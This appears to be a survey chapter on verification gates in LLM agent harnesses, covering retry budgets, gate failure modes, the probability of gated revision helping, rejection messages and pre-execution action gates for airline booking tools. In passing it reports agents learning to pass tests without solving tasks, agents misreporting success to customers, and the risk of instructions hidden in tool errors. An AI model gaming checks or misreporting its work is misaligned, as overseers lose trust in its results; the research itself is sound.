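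Afoud and Wu draw no statistical conclusions from so few runs, and they point out that the verified versions had both gates and guards. The guard against repeated actions alone could have prevented the endless tool calls, so the pilot doesn't show that checking answers helped. They had also meant to study *silent errors*, wrong answers that give no sign of a problem, but no version produced any.

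The result for plain ReAct probably reflects the weak 8B model more than the design, because the model never used the action that ends a run. In exploratory runs with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, the unverified agents finished, but they gave fluent wrong answers on harder questions. The gates rejected none of these answers, though a judge rejected some. With stronger models, the benefit seen in the pilot will probably shrink, and more of the errors are ones these gates miss.

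### Retry budgets

A loop that sends rejected work back to the model needs a rule for stopping. *Bounded Loops* limits both the total number of attempts, *m*, and the number of consecutive attempts without progress, *w*. If the last progress came at attempt *j*, the loop makes at most min(*m*, *w* + *j*) attempts. With *m* = 10 and *w* = 3, a loop that last made progress at attempt 4 stops by attempt 7. The gate's evidence determines what counts as progress, so the agent can't extend the loop by claiming to be nearly done.

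A limit on attempts is harder to set when a failure late in a task can reopen an earlier step, because reopening a step also restores its attempts. If every step had its own allowance of repairs, two steps could reopen each other forever. *Bounded Loops* therefore sets one limit, *R*, on the rounds of repair in the whole run. The run can then take at most (*R* + 1) times the sum of the attempts allowed for each step. With three steps, four attempts per step and two rounds of repair, the operator knows before the run begins that it can take at most 36 attempts.

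Designs differ most in what happens when the budget runs out. VReAct abstains. *StateGate* (2026), a harness for long chains of analysis, sends the agent a list of missing items and repeats the stage up to a set number of times, then stops and issues a failure report. Its validator counts only files on disk and ignores the agent's account of its work. *WINSYN* discards a question if it can't produce a valid answer within the budget, which loses little because a data generator can write another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends escalating the problem.

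JevAct instead lets the work through when the revisions run out. It allows two revisions of a proposed database change, and one when the agent tries to give up or transfer the customer to a human. After that, the harness carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. A faulty check therefore can't block the agent for long, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden action can eventually carry it out. The check's verdict isn't binding under Afoud and Wu's second condition.

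Checks that block a proposal only temporarily can still be useful. On telecom support tasks, JevAct raised the share of problems that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in all three runs from 74.6% to 82.5%. The most important check in these tasks, the one on giving up, relies on a model's judgement, so the gain doesn't show that code checks work on their own. Letting an unchecked proposal through is also easier to defend when the agent is ending a conversation too early than when it is about to cancel a booking.

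### When the gate itself crashes

A gate can also fail to return a result, for instance because of a bug in its code. Reddy and colleagues chose a *fail-open* design for their airline agent: if a gate crashes, the harness records the error and allows the tool call. This prevents bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate requests. But an unusual call that crashes the gate also goes through unchecked, and unusual calls may be the ones that most need checking. A *fail-closed* design blocks the call instead, which is safer for actions that are hard to undo but can stop the agent from working at all.

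*Bounded Loops* gives gates a third verdict, "could not judge", in addition to pass and reject, so that not every crash has to be handled the same way. Suppose a gate can't read a file. If the agent was supposed to write that file, the gate should reject the work so that the agent can fix it. If the file is the gate's own reference data, retrying won't help and the run should stop with an error. The two cases can look identical at run time, so the loop's developer lists in advance the files that the agent may not change.

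Before the authors adopted this rule, 24 checkers ended the run whenever the agent produced an empty or malformed file, although the agent could have corrected it. This mistake also removed 84 of 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work from the error statistics as "not judged", which made the gates look better than they were.

### Deciding when to reflect

An acceptance gate requires a finished candidate, but an agent midway through a long task may have only a list of its past actions to test. A trigger gate can use that list to determine when to interrupt the agent and prompt it to reflect. Reflexion's rule against repeating an action was an early example.

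dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, combine a trigger gate with an action gate. Their agent, published in September 2026, carries out elementary science tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation. A small, fast model proposes most actions, and a slower one, Qwen2.5-7B, makes plans. Before each action, a program compares it with the actions that are valid at that moment. It corrects small mismatches and drops anything else that is invalid.

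After each action, other code checks for signs of stagnation, such as repeated observations, actions that have no effect, or long wandering between rooms. The harness calls a critic, again Qwen2.5-7B, only when these signs cross a threshold. The critic receives a report on what has gone wrong and returns up to five corrective actions, which must pass the same validity check as any others. The harness allows three calls per episode and enforces a pause between them.

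With this module, the average score rose from 51.67 to 64.33 out of 100, and the success rate from 23.99% to 41.33%. The program dropped about 20 actions per episode, while the harness called the critic only 1.35 times. dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that most of the gain came from filtering actions. This is plausible, but their main evidence is the number of dropped actions and critic calls, because they did not run the filter without the critic. The filter also needs a list of valid actions, which a simulation can supply but which is unavailable on most real websites.

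Allowing the critic six calls instead of three lowered the score to 52.95, which removed nearly all of the gain. The action filter was still in place, so the extra interventions probably interrupted plans that would have worked.

ReflexGrad uses a similar trigger with a less reliable signal. Kadu and Krishnan (2025), in *ReflexGrad*, tested it on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. After every action, a language model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10. Ordinary code then applies these rules:

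- If the last five scores are all below 4, the harness asks for a diagnosis of the failure and a new plan of one to three subgoals.
- For the next five steps, the agent follows that plan and the harness makes no further revisions.
- At other times, a model makes a small revision to the agent's written instructions after every third step.

ReflexGrad requires five low scores in a row before it makes a new plan, so a single bad score can't trigger one. But the scores are model outputs and only the rule that acts on them is deterministic, so ReflexGrad is a mixture of judge and gate by the definitions used here. The agent in dos Santos and Oliveira's study instead detects stagnation directly from the recorded actions and observations.

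In one published example, an agent that has to heat a tomato tries to use the stove. After several consecutive scores of 1 and 2, it receives a diagnosis that the game requires a microwave, and it then completes the task.

Kadu and Krishnan tested the parts separately on 134 tasks, with ten runs of each version:

| Version | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Diagnosis and new plan only | 53.0% | 42.5% |
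| Small revisions only | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| Both, with the routing rule | 88.1% | 75.4% |

On both models, the combination gained more than the sum of the two parts' separate gains. But these results don't isolate the value of the trigger, because no version reflected equally often at other times. In their July workshop talk, *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, Kadu and Krishnan (2026) listed versions with fixed and random timing as their next experiments. They also planned to try a progress signal that doesn't come from a language model.

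Changing the trigger had only a modest effect in the tests they did run. Success with GPT-5 stayed between 84.3% and 88.1% as they varied the number of low scores required and the cutoff for a low score. Triggering after just three low scores was among the worst settings. This is in the same direction as the harm from extra critic calls in ScienceWorld, but the effect is much smaller.

Kadu and Krishnan also examined 33 tasks that ReflexGrad failed with Qwen-3-8B. Inflated progress scores accounted for four of the failures, and in eight the agent didn't reach the right place in time. In the other 21, the model lacked a fact about the game. For example, it could identify that the food was not heating, but not that it needed the microwave.

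## How does a gate change the odds that a revision helps?

Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so its value depends on how often each happens. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *d* the chance that a revision spoils a right answer, and *r* the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If the model revises every answer once, with no gate, accuracy becomes

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

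The first term is the share of answers that were right and stay right, and the second is the share that were wrong and that the revision corrects. Revision therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* exceeds *ad*. For example, if *a* = 0.8, *d* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. It falls even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

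Zhang measured both rates on the BoolQ reading questions. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy fell because about 89% of its first answers were already right. It made 122 corrections and 159 new errors. OLMo-3.1-32B corrected only 20.7% of its wrong answers but made just 1.4% of its right answers wrong, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

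Further rounds of revision don't remove the problem. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that if *d*, the chance of breaking a right answer, and *r*, the chance of fixing a wrong one, stay the same from round to round, accuracy converges to *r*/(*r* + *d*) from any starting value. In the illustration that limit is 75%, so repeated revision lowers the accuracy of a model that starts at 80% and raises that of one that starts at 50%. The formula matched five rounds of revision fairly well on older models such as Llama-3-8B. If a perfect verifier protects every right answer, *d* is zero and the limit is 100%.

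### Adding a trigger gate

Now let a trigger gate choose which answers the model revises. Its false-acceptance rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false-rejection rate *b* is the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer is lost only if the gate rejects it and the revision then spoils it. A wrong answer is repaired only if the gate catches it and the revision succeeds. Accuracy becomes

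*a*(1 − *bd*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*r*

With illustrative rates of *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, the earlier example gives 0.796 + 0.048 = 0.844. The gate misses a fifth of the errors, which reduces repairs by 1.2 percentage points, but it prevents 7.6 points of damage.

In terms of odds, ungated revision helps when *r*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds that the first answer was right. Here *r*/*d* is 3 and the odds are 4, so revision does not help. The gate multiplies *r*/*d* by (1 − *f*)/*b*, which is 16 here, and the result, 48, is well above 4. Even a gate that caught only half of the errors and wrongly rejected a third of the right answers would give a very small gain in this example.

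Gating can still do worse than revising every answer if revision rarely spoils a correct answer and the gate misses many errors. The formula also assumes that the errors the gate catches are as easy to repair as the ones it misses, which may not be true.

### Retrying until an attempt passes

A trigger gate alone lets the revision through unchecked. In the full loop, the gate checks every attempt. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, both derive what happens if the attempts are independent. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right. The chance that an attempt passes is then

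*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *T* attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*. The share of accepted answers that are right is *p*(1 − *b*)/*q*, which doesn't depend on *T*.

For illustration, suppose *p* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.05, so that *q* = 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44.

| Attempts allowed (illustration) | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Abstention | Share of accepted answers that are right |
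|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0% | 6.0% | 56.0% | 86% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 9.4% | 31.4% | 86% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 12.3% | 9.8% | 86% |
| 8 | 85.5% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 86% |

Extra attempts turn abstentions into accepted answers, but they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Every attempt faces the same gate, and an answer that passes on the fourth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

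Raising the share of passing answers that are right takes a better gate or better attempts. Aksu shows that a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − *b*)/*f*, where *b* is the false-rejection rate and *f* is the false-acceptance rate. In the illustration, the odds start at 2 to 3 and the multiplier is 9.5, which gives 19 to 3, or 86%. Halving the false-acceptance rate would raise the share to 93%, while halving the false-rejection rate would raise it only to 87%. Adding a second gate with the same error rates would raise it to 98% if the two gates' errors were independent. Running the same deterministic gate twice adds nothing, because it returns the same result.

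False rejections matter more when an agent has few attempts. Iyengar studied a coding agent and a model that scored its patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter discarded correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

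### Why the attempts aren't independent

Some tasks are much harder than others, so a failed attempt suggests that the next one will fail too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in 27% of attempts on average. According to Iyengar, ten attempts include a right answer only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If every problem were equally hard, the figure would be 96%.

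Mixed difficulty also lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with one group of easy tasks and one of hard tasks. For illustration, suppose the gate is the same as before and the average chance of a right attempt is still 0.4, but the chance is 0.75 on half the tasks and 0.05 on the other half. With one attempt, 86% of accepted answers are right. With four, only 77% are, and 56% of runs end in a right answer, compared with 78% if every task had a 0.4 chance. Most of the extra attempts go to hard tasks, where two out of three answers that pass are wrong.

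A gate also tends to repeat its mistakes. If it can't read intervals, it will reject a correct answer every time the model writes it as one. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between rule-based checkers' errors on eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to the same maths question, so the eight answers carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may come from the difficulty of the questions, which Xin did not separate out.

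Reflection deliberately makes attempts depend on each other, because the model learns why the gate rejected its last attempt and uses that to write the next one. This should raise *p*, but it can also raise *f*, because the model may learn to pass the gate without getting better at the task. The pass rate can then rise even as fewer runs end in a right answer. Suppose *f* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 after the first rejection and *p* stays at 0.4. After four attempts, the share of runs that end in a pass rises from 90% to 95%, but the share that end in a right answer falls from 78% to 73%, and the other 22% pass with a wrong answer.

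In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) checked patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet against tests that the same model had written. Of the 229 first patches that passed, 21.8% were wrong according to hidden tests or the project's existing ones. The other 220 went through up to 15 rounds of test-guided revision, after which 22 passed, and 14 of those were wrong.

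The jump from 21.8% to 64% could come from selection as well as from the model learning to satisfy the tests. The second group contained only issues where the first patch had failed, so they were probably harder, and hard tasks produce more false passes even without learning. The revision step could also edit the tests. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and the supporting details and told the model only whether its patch had passed, 8 of the 14 newly passing patches were still wrong. This suggests that selection explains a good part of the jump, though the samples are too small to settle it.

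Nor is *f* a fixed property of the gate, since Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the same tests more often.

### Keeping a reflection only if measured risk falls

An acceptance gate can compare two versions instead of passing or failing one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, a paper from September, apply this to agents that store their reflections in a written memory and read it before later attempts. They define the *risk* of a memory as a score from 0 (best) to 1. To measure it, the harness runs the task with that memory under a fixed procedure, and a deterministic program scores the result. Their *verifier-gated update* has four steps:

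1. The harness measures the risk of the current memory.
2. The model sees the output and the checker's diagnosis, and writes a reflection.
3. The harness adds the reflection to a copy of the memory and measures the copy's risk in the same way.
4. If the copy's risk is strictly lower, the copy replaces the current memory. Otherwise the harness discards it.

Measured risk can therefore never rise. Under the theorem, it falls to zero if the model's reflections meet two conditions. While the risk *R* is above zero, the chance that the gate accepts the next reflection must be at least *c*₁*R*^*β*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. An accepted reflection must also remove, on average, at least a fixed fraction *c*₂ of the remaining risk.

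Under these assumptions, measured risk converges to zero with probability 1. With *c* = *c*₁*c*₂ and a starting risk of *R*₀, the expected risk after *T* rounds is at most:

- (1 − *c*)^*T* · *R*₀ if *β* = 0
- (*R*₀^(−*β*) + *cβT*)^(−1/*β*) if *β* is above 0

The exponent *β* describes how much harder it becomes to find an improvement as the work gets better. For example, if *R*₀ = 0.6 and *c* = 0.15, the bound after 20 rounds is about 0.02 when *β* = 0 and 0.21 when *β* = 1. In experiments with MiniMax-M2.7 agents, Chen and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.52 from three runs and used that estimate to predict the risk in two other runs, with a correlation of 0.94.

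If the check only passes or fails, risk is 0 or 1, and the theorem simply describes retrying until something passes. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) has a comparable result for loops that pair a model with a formal verifier. It estimates the number of steps needed as four divided by the chance that a step reduces the error.

The assumption about acceptance is strong because it requires that, from every imperfect memory, the model has some chance of writing a reflection that immediately lowers the risk. A model that lacks a necessary fact may have no such chance, like the agent in the ReflexGrad experiments that didn't know it needed the microwave. The gate also blocks any series of revisions that must worsen the score before improving it.

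Without a gate, every reflection enters the memory, including harmful ones. Chen and colleagues show that error can then level off above zero if harmful reflections keep arriving. In the illustration, the simple accuracy formula likewise has a limit of 75%, which leaves a permanent error of 25%.

They also prove that a gate needs evidence from outside the text. A model could write exactly the same reflections in two environments, but the ones that help in the first could do harm in the second. No gate that reads only the text can improve the results in both, because it must treat them alike. Park and Choi's website experiment had this structure, because nothing in the files showed whether testimonials raised sign-ups. This result doesn't apply when the text alone settles the question, as a complete mathematical proof does.

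### Noisy checks

Many agents give different results on the same task from one run to the next, so a worse memory can beat a better one by luck. For this case, Chen and colleagues replace the single measurement with the average of *K* independent runs of each memory. The gate accepts a new memory only if its average risk plus a margin is below the old memory's average minus the same margin. The margin is

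√(ln(4/*δ*) / 2*K*)

where *δ* is the chance of error allowed in that round. The probability that every accepted change truly lowers the expected risk is then at least 1 minus the sum of the *δ* values over all rounds.

With *δ* = 0.05, this guarantee requires about 220 runs of each memory to confirm an observed drop of 0.2. In the experiments, a gate that used one noisy measurement accepted 28.4% of the changes that made things worse, and a gate that used five accepted 6.8%. But with *K* = 5, the two margins together cover the whole scale from 0 to 1 unless *δ* is above about 0.33. The five-run gate therefore either used a looser rule or had a very weak guarantee.

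A sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested one on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts. The model answers the same questions with the old and new prompts, and the test starts with a stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new prompt leads to a correct answer, and by 0.5 when only the old one does. The gate accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight questions answered correctly only with the new prompt. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false improvements. The sequential test accepted almost none. It limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each change, but not for the run as a whole.

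Reusing the same test questions creates another problem, because each verdict reveals something about them that later changes can exploit. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that covers the whole run. It reveals only whether it accepted a change, and requires stronger evidence as rounds and acceptances accumulate. In 200-round runs with Qwen2.5-7B, none of the changes it accepted were false improvements, compared with up to 20.7% under other rules. Final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The drawback is that the model never learns which questions it failed.

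### Incomplete checks

The convergence result concerns only measured risk. To extend it to the task itself, Chen and colleagues add a *calibration* assumption that the true shortfall in the work is at most a constant *L* times the measured risk, so zero measured risk means the task is solved. They consider this assumption reasonable for a complete formal checker or an exact table of the best possible moves, but not for an incomplete test suite.

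If even one reachable memory has a risk score of zero while the task is unsolved, no value of *L* works. For example, the median function that averaged the smallest and largest items passed both tests but was still wrong. The update can't recover from such a state because risk can't fall below zero, so the gate rejects every later reflection, including one that would fix the fault.

An incomplete check can also let through a harmful revision before the measured risk reaches zero, because a change may pass one more test and break something that no test covers. The theorem puts no limit on that damage. When Chen and colleagues compared the gate's decisions with a separate measure of true risk, they found that it had accepted 6.2% of the harmful reflections, compared with 34.5% for a gate that used only text. Each harmful reflection that the code gate accepted had lowered the measured risk.

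## What should a gate tell the model when it rejects?

The message a harness sends the model after a rejection affects how likely the next attempt is to be right. It can be a bare "wrong, try again" or a full diagnosis with a list of permitted corrections. In July 2026, Ray and Goyal compared several kinds of message using a harness called VeriHarness, keeping the tasks, the gate and the call limit the same.

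### Four messages for one mistake

VeriHarness runs the usual loop, in which only the gate can accept a candidate. In the main experiment, the candidates were plans for small text adventure games generated by TextWorld. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the harness ran it from the start of the game and passed it only if it won.

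In one game, the model planned to `go east`, `open chest` and `take spork`. The second command failed because the chest was already open. This is how the same failure looks in each kind of message:

| Kind of message | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw error | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." (The count starts at zero.) |
| Location and observed value | A JSON record with an error label, the location `commands[1]` and the rejected command `open chest` |
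| Location, observed value and alternatives, in prose | Sentences giving the location, the rejected command and 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, in JSON | The JSON record above, with the same 12 commands in an extra field |

Every retry also included the rejected plan. After receiving the last kind of message, the model changed `open chest` to `examine type 4 chest`, and `take spork` to `take spork from type 4 chest`, a command from the list. The new plan won the game.

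### What made the difference

Ray and Goyal ran the same 50 games with each message and each of two models, allowing at most four calls per game.

| Message | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, games solved | Llama-3.1-8B, games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and observed value | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| All three, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All three, in JSON | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

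Most of the gain came from the alternatives. Giving only the location and the rejected command did little better than giving the raw error. Prose worked as well as JSON. The JSON version needed slightly fewer calls, but it also included an error label that the prose lacked.

On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight added no wins when the models received only the raw error. Qwen stayed at 4 wins and Llama at 2. With the full JSON message, Qwen rose from 11 to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11. One possible reason is that the models always chose their most likely next token, so a prompt with little new information tended to produce much the same plan. But the gap between the two messages remained when Qwen used random sampling. In three repeats of 20 games, it solved 5 or 6 with the raw error and 14 to 16 with the full JSON message.

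With the raw error, 35 of Qwen's 36 failures ended on an invalid command, compared with only 2 of 15 with the full message in prose. The other 13 plans presumably ran without errors but didn't win. The models seem to have learned from the list which commands the game accepts more than how to finish the quest.

Both models date from 2024 and ran with compressed weights, so they are small and old by late-2026 standards. A stronger model might work out valid commands from a shorter message.

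None of these messages can help if the gate misses the error. Ray and Goyal checked this with Qwen on 15 Python tasks from HumanEval, where the gate ran one visible test and the full test suite stayed hidden. All 15 first answers passed the visible test, but one was wrong. The harness had no failure to report, so every version finished with 14 correct answers.

### Why location helped more in an earlier experiment

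A well-known result seems to conflict with the finding that location adds little. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first mistake in each. Of five models asked to find the mistakes, the best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. But when PaLM 2 retried from the marked mistake, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it retried from a random step.

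Most of the wrong answers therefore stayed wrong even with the true location, but the location clearly helped more than it did in TextWorld. One reason is that the two harnesses used it differently. Tyen and colleagues' harness cut the reasoning off just before the mistake, sampled that step again until it got a different one (up to eight times), and let the model continue from there. Code acted on the location, and the model never saw it. In VeriHarness, the model itself had to act on the location, with the rejected plan still in its prompt.

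Keeping a failed attempt in the prompt can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Recording a failed tool call in the transcript raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. The wording of the call itself accounted for 83% of the harm, so a clearer error message would have prevented little of it. The models in Ray and Goyal's study are much larger and may be less prone to this.

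The other difference is whether the model already has the facts it needs. In word sorting, the question contains all the words, so a second try at the faulty step can succeed without new facts. A TextWorld plan depends on facts about the game, such as whether the chest is open and what it is called ("type 4 chest"), and a message that the second command failed doesn't supply them. This difference probably matters more, because the list of alternatives worked even though the rejected plan was still in the prompt.

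### Does the list give away the answer?

One objection to listing the allowed actions is that the list reveals part of the solution. In the game with the spork, it included the winning command. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, make a similar point that anyone can solve a multiple-choice question from rejections alone by never repeating an answer. Ray and Goyal did not test a program that picks commands from the list at random. Such a test would have shown how much can be achieved with the list but without a model's judgement.

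The list was not a complete solution, though. It contained up to 12 commands in the game's order, not ranked by usefulness, and Qwen still failed 28% of its games and Llama 42% with the full JSON message. The objection is strongest if the result is taken as evidence that models reason well from feedback. It matters much less to someone building an agent, if the gate can produce the list without knowing the solution.

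Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, found a similar pattern with newer models. Their program checks tool results for signs of a fault, such as a negative price. When it finds one, it adds a note that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent may ignore the note, so the program is not a gate. Across four models from the DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 families, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% on workflows from ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures. In separate tests, the gain disappeared when the note left out the recovery tools and returned when it included them. A general caution worked as well as a specific diagnosis. The list of tools came from public information about them and usually gave the agent more than one option.

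### When the gate can't list alternatives

Most gates can't list every acceptable answer. A failed unit test, for example, can't list all the correct programs, but it can report the expected result and the actual one.

Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, tested this kind of message on programs that generate music. Suppose the user asks for a drum hit on every quarter of a cycle, and the program plays each one an eighth late. The checker reports:

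- the requirement that the program broke;
- the time of the first late hit (1/8) and the nearest permitted times (0 and 1/4);
- the piece of code that caused the delay;
- the requirements that the program already meets, so that the repair doesn't break them.

On 600 faulty programs, GLM-5.2 repaired 96 with these reports and 31 with a general failure message. DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 115 with the reports and 26 with the general message. The reports clearly helped, but more than 80% of the programs remained faulty with either model. The reports also come close to listing alternatives, since they include the nearest permitted times for the hit.

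It is unclear which part of the report matters most. In a follow-up with 600 artificial faults, models repaired 85.0% when the message left out both the offending event and the code location, and 84.2% when it included both. As in TextWorld, the location added nothing, but these faults were easy enough that there was little room for improvement. In another of Ding's experiments, simple repair rules, such as replacing a wrong tempo with the requested one, fixed all 936 artificial faults without a model.

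A harness should not necessarily send all this detail before the first attempt. When Ding gave models a correct, machine-readable version of the requirements along with the request, the share of programs that met them fell from 23.2% to 18.7%. The request already stated the requirements, so the added text contained no new information.

### When a bare message is enough

In several experiments, a detailed message added little to a bare rejection. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini generated graphs under a set of constraints. Telling it only whether it had passed gave 75% of the total gain over retrying without a check.

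*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that write queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. For 1,917 queries that had failed a check, the researchers compared the database's raw error messages with hints that a model had written after an analysis of the database's schema. After repair, 19.9% of the queries returned exactly the right result with the raw errors and 20.9% with the hints. They conclude that the benefit comes from detecting a failure and retrying, not from sophisticated feedback.

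However, the model that repaired the queries had the schema in its prompt in both versions, so it could see the valid names even when the raw error didn't list them. The result is therefore compatible with Ray and Goyal's. The same applies to Tomczak's (2026) result for *CYGNET*, a gate for Cypher queries that suggests similar names when a query uses one that doesn't exist. According to Prokopiou and colleagues, Tomczak found that a plain prose message worked nearly as well as the most elaborate structured one. The prose version also came with a summary of the schema.

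Stechly and colleagues varied how much detail the model received after a rejection, using tasks where it had all the rules but the set of possible answers was large. They gave GPT-4 up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems per task, and an exact checker decided when to stop.

| Task | Verdict only | First error | Every error | Original prompt repeated, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% |
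| Colour a graph | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Plan how to stack blocks | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| The same planning task with obscure names | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

Detailed messages made a large difference only in the block-stacking task. They were useless in the last task, which has the same logic but uses names that hide what the actions mean. GPT-4 could apparently use an error message about blocks but not one about actions whose meaning it didn't recognise, though newer models may do better. On the other tasks, most of the benefit came from having many attempts and a reliable check.

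Many real tools return too little information for software to act on. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) reports 21 deliberately caused failures on ten servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The machine-readable fields marked 18 of them as failures, but never gave a specific cause or a repair that a program could carry out. The prose in the error messages often contained more, but a model or a person has to interpret it.

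### Where the message appears

The effect of a message can also depend on where the harness puts it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on failed tool calls. When the agent couldn't fix the cause, such as a missing permission, the right response was to stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's output. It did so in only 2% when the harness deleted the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier message, but in 100% when the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message.

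Llama-3.1-8B showed the same large effect. Without these two models, the two ways of delivering the note scored almost the same on average. On ToolMaze, notes in a new user message raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. These gains also reflect the advice in the notes, such as whether to retry.

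That advice can cause harm if the harness misclassifies the error. Woo and colleagues point out that an agent advised to retry a payment after an error may pay twice, because the first payment may have gone through despite the error. Putting a tool's error text in a user message also gives the text more authority, which an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in the error.

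## Can a gate stop a wrong action before it is carried out?

An error message can help an agent only if its wrong action produces an error. Many business tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids, and the agent sees the same confirmation as it would after a correct action. An action gate checks the request before the tool runs. In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested such gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database.

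### Silent policy violations

The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, but the booking tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then marks it as cancelled, regardless of the fare rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) points out that the policy document contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the policy's cancellation rules.

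Reddy and colleagues call the result a *silent policy violation*. In 78% of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. The agent may then also tell the customer that all went well. Some of these failures were probably ordinary mistakes rather than policy violations, since booking the wrong flight also leaves the database wrong without causing an error.

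Reflection is of little help here, because the model would have to doubt an action that appeared to succeed. Running the task again doesn't solve the problem either. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but in all five runs on only 8.0% of the tasks. An operator could repeat the failed runs if they were recognisable, but nothing in the record identifies them.

### Four gates and one refused cancellation

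The main experiment used four gates, each a short Python function:

| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that isn't eligible under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flown segments |
| Baggage | Charging the wrong price for bags, or removing bags against policy |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a reservation |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't looked up in the current session |

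The harness runs the gates in order. At the first rejection, it skips the tool call and gives the agent the gate's reason in place of a result. These gates fail open, letting the call through if they crash. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) fails closed, blocking a call whenever the data that a rule needs is missing or malformed. This matters most for rules phrased as negatives. A rule that allows a cancellation if no flight has been flown could otherwise approve one because the flight data was missing. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that the checking program follows the rules' formal meaning, though the proof doesn't show that the rules match the airline's policy.

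Zhang and colleagues put a similar gate, with 16 rules, in front of the same booking system. One of the runs they describe shows the whole sequence.

1. The customer asks to cancel a reservation and confirms the request when the agent asks.
2. The agent calls the cancellation tool.
3. The gate looks up the reservation. The policy requires a booking made within the past 24 hours, a flight that the airline has cancelled, a business-class ticket or insurance. None of these applies, so the gate rejects the call.
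4. The agent receives a tool error that names the rule and lists the four conditions.
5. The agent gives up the cancellation and explains to the customer why none of the conditions applies. The reservation stays as it was, and the run passes.

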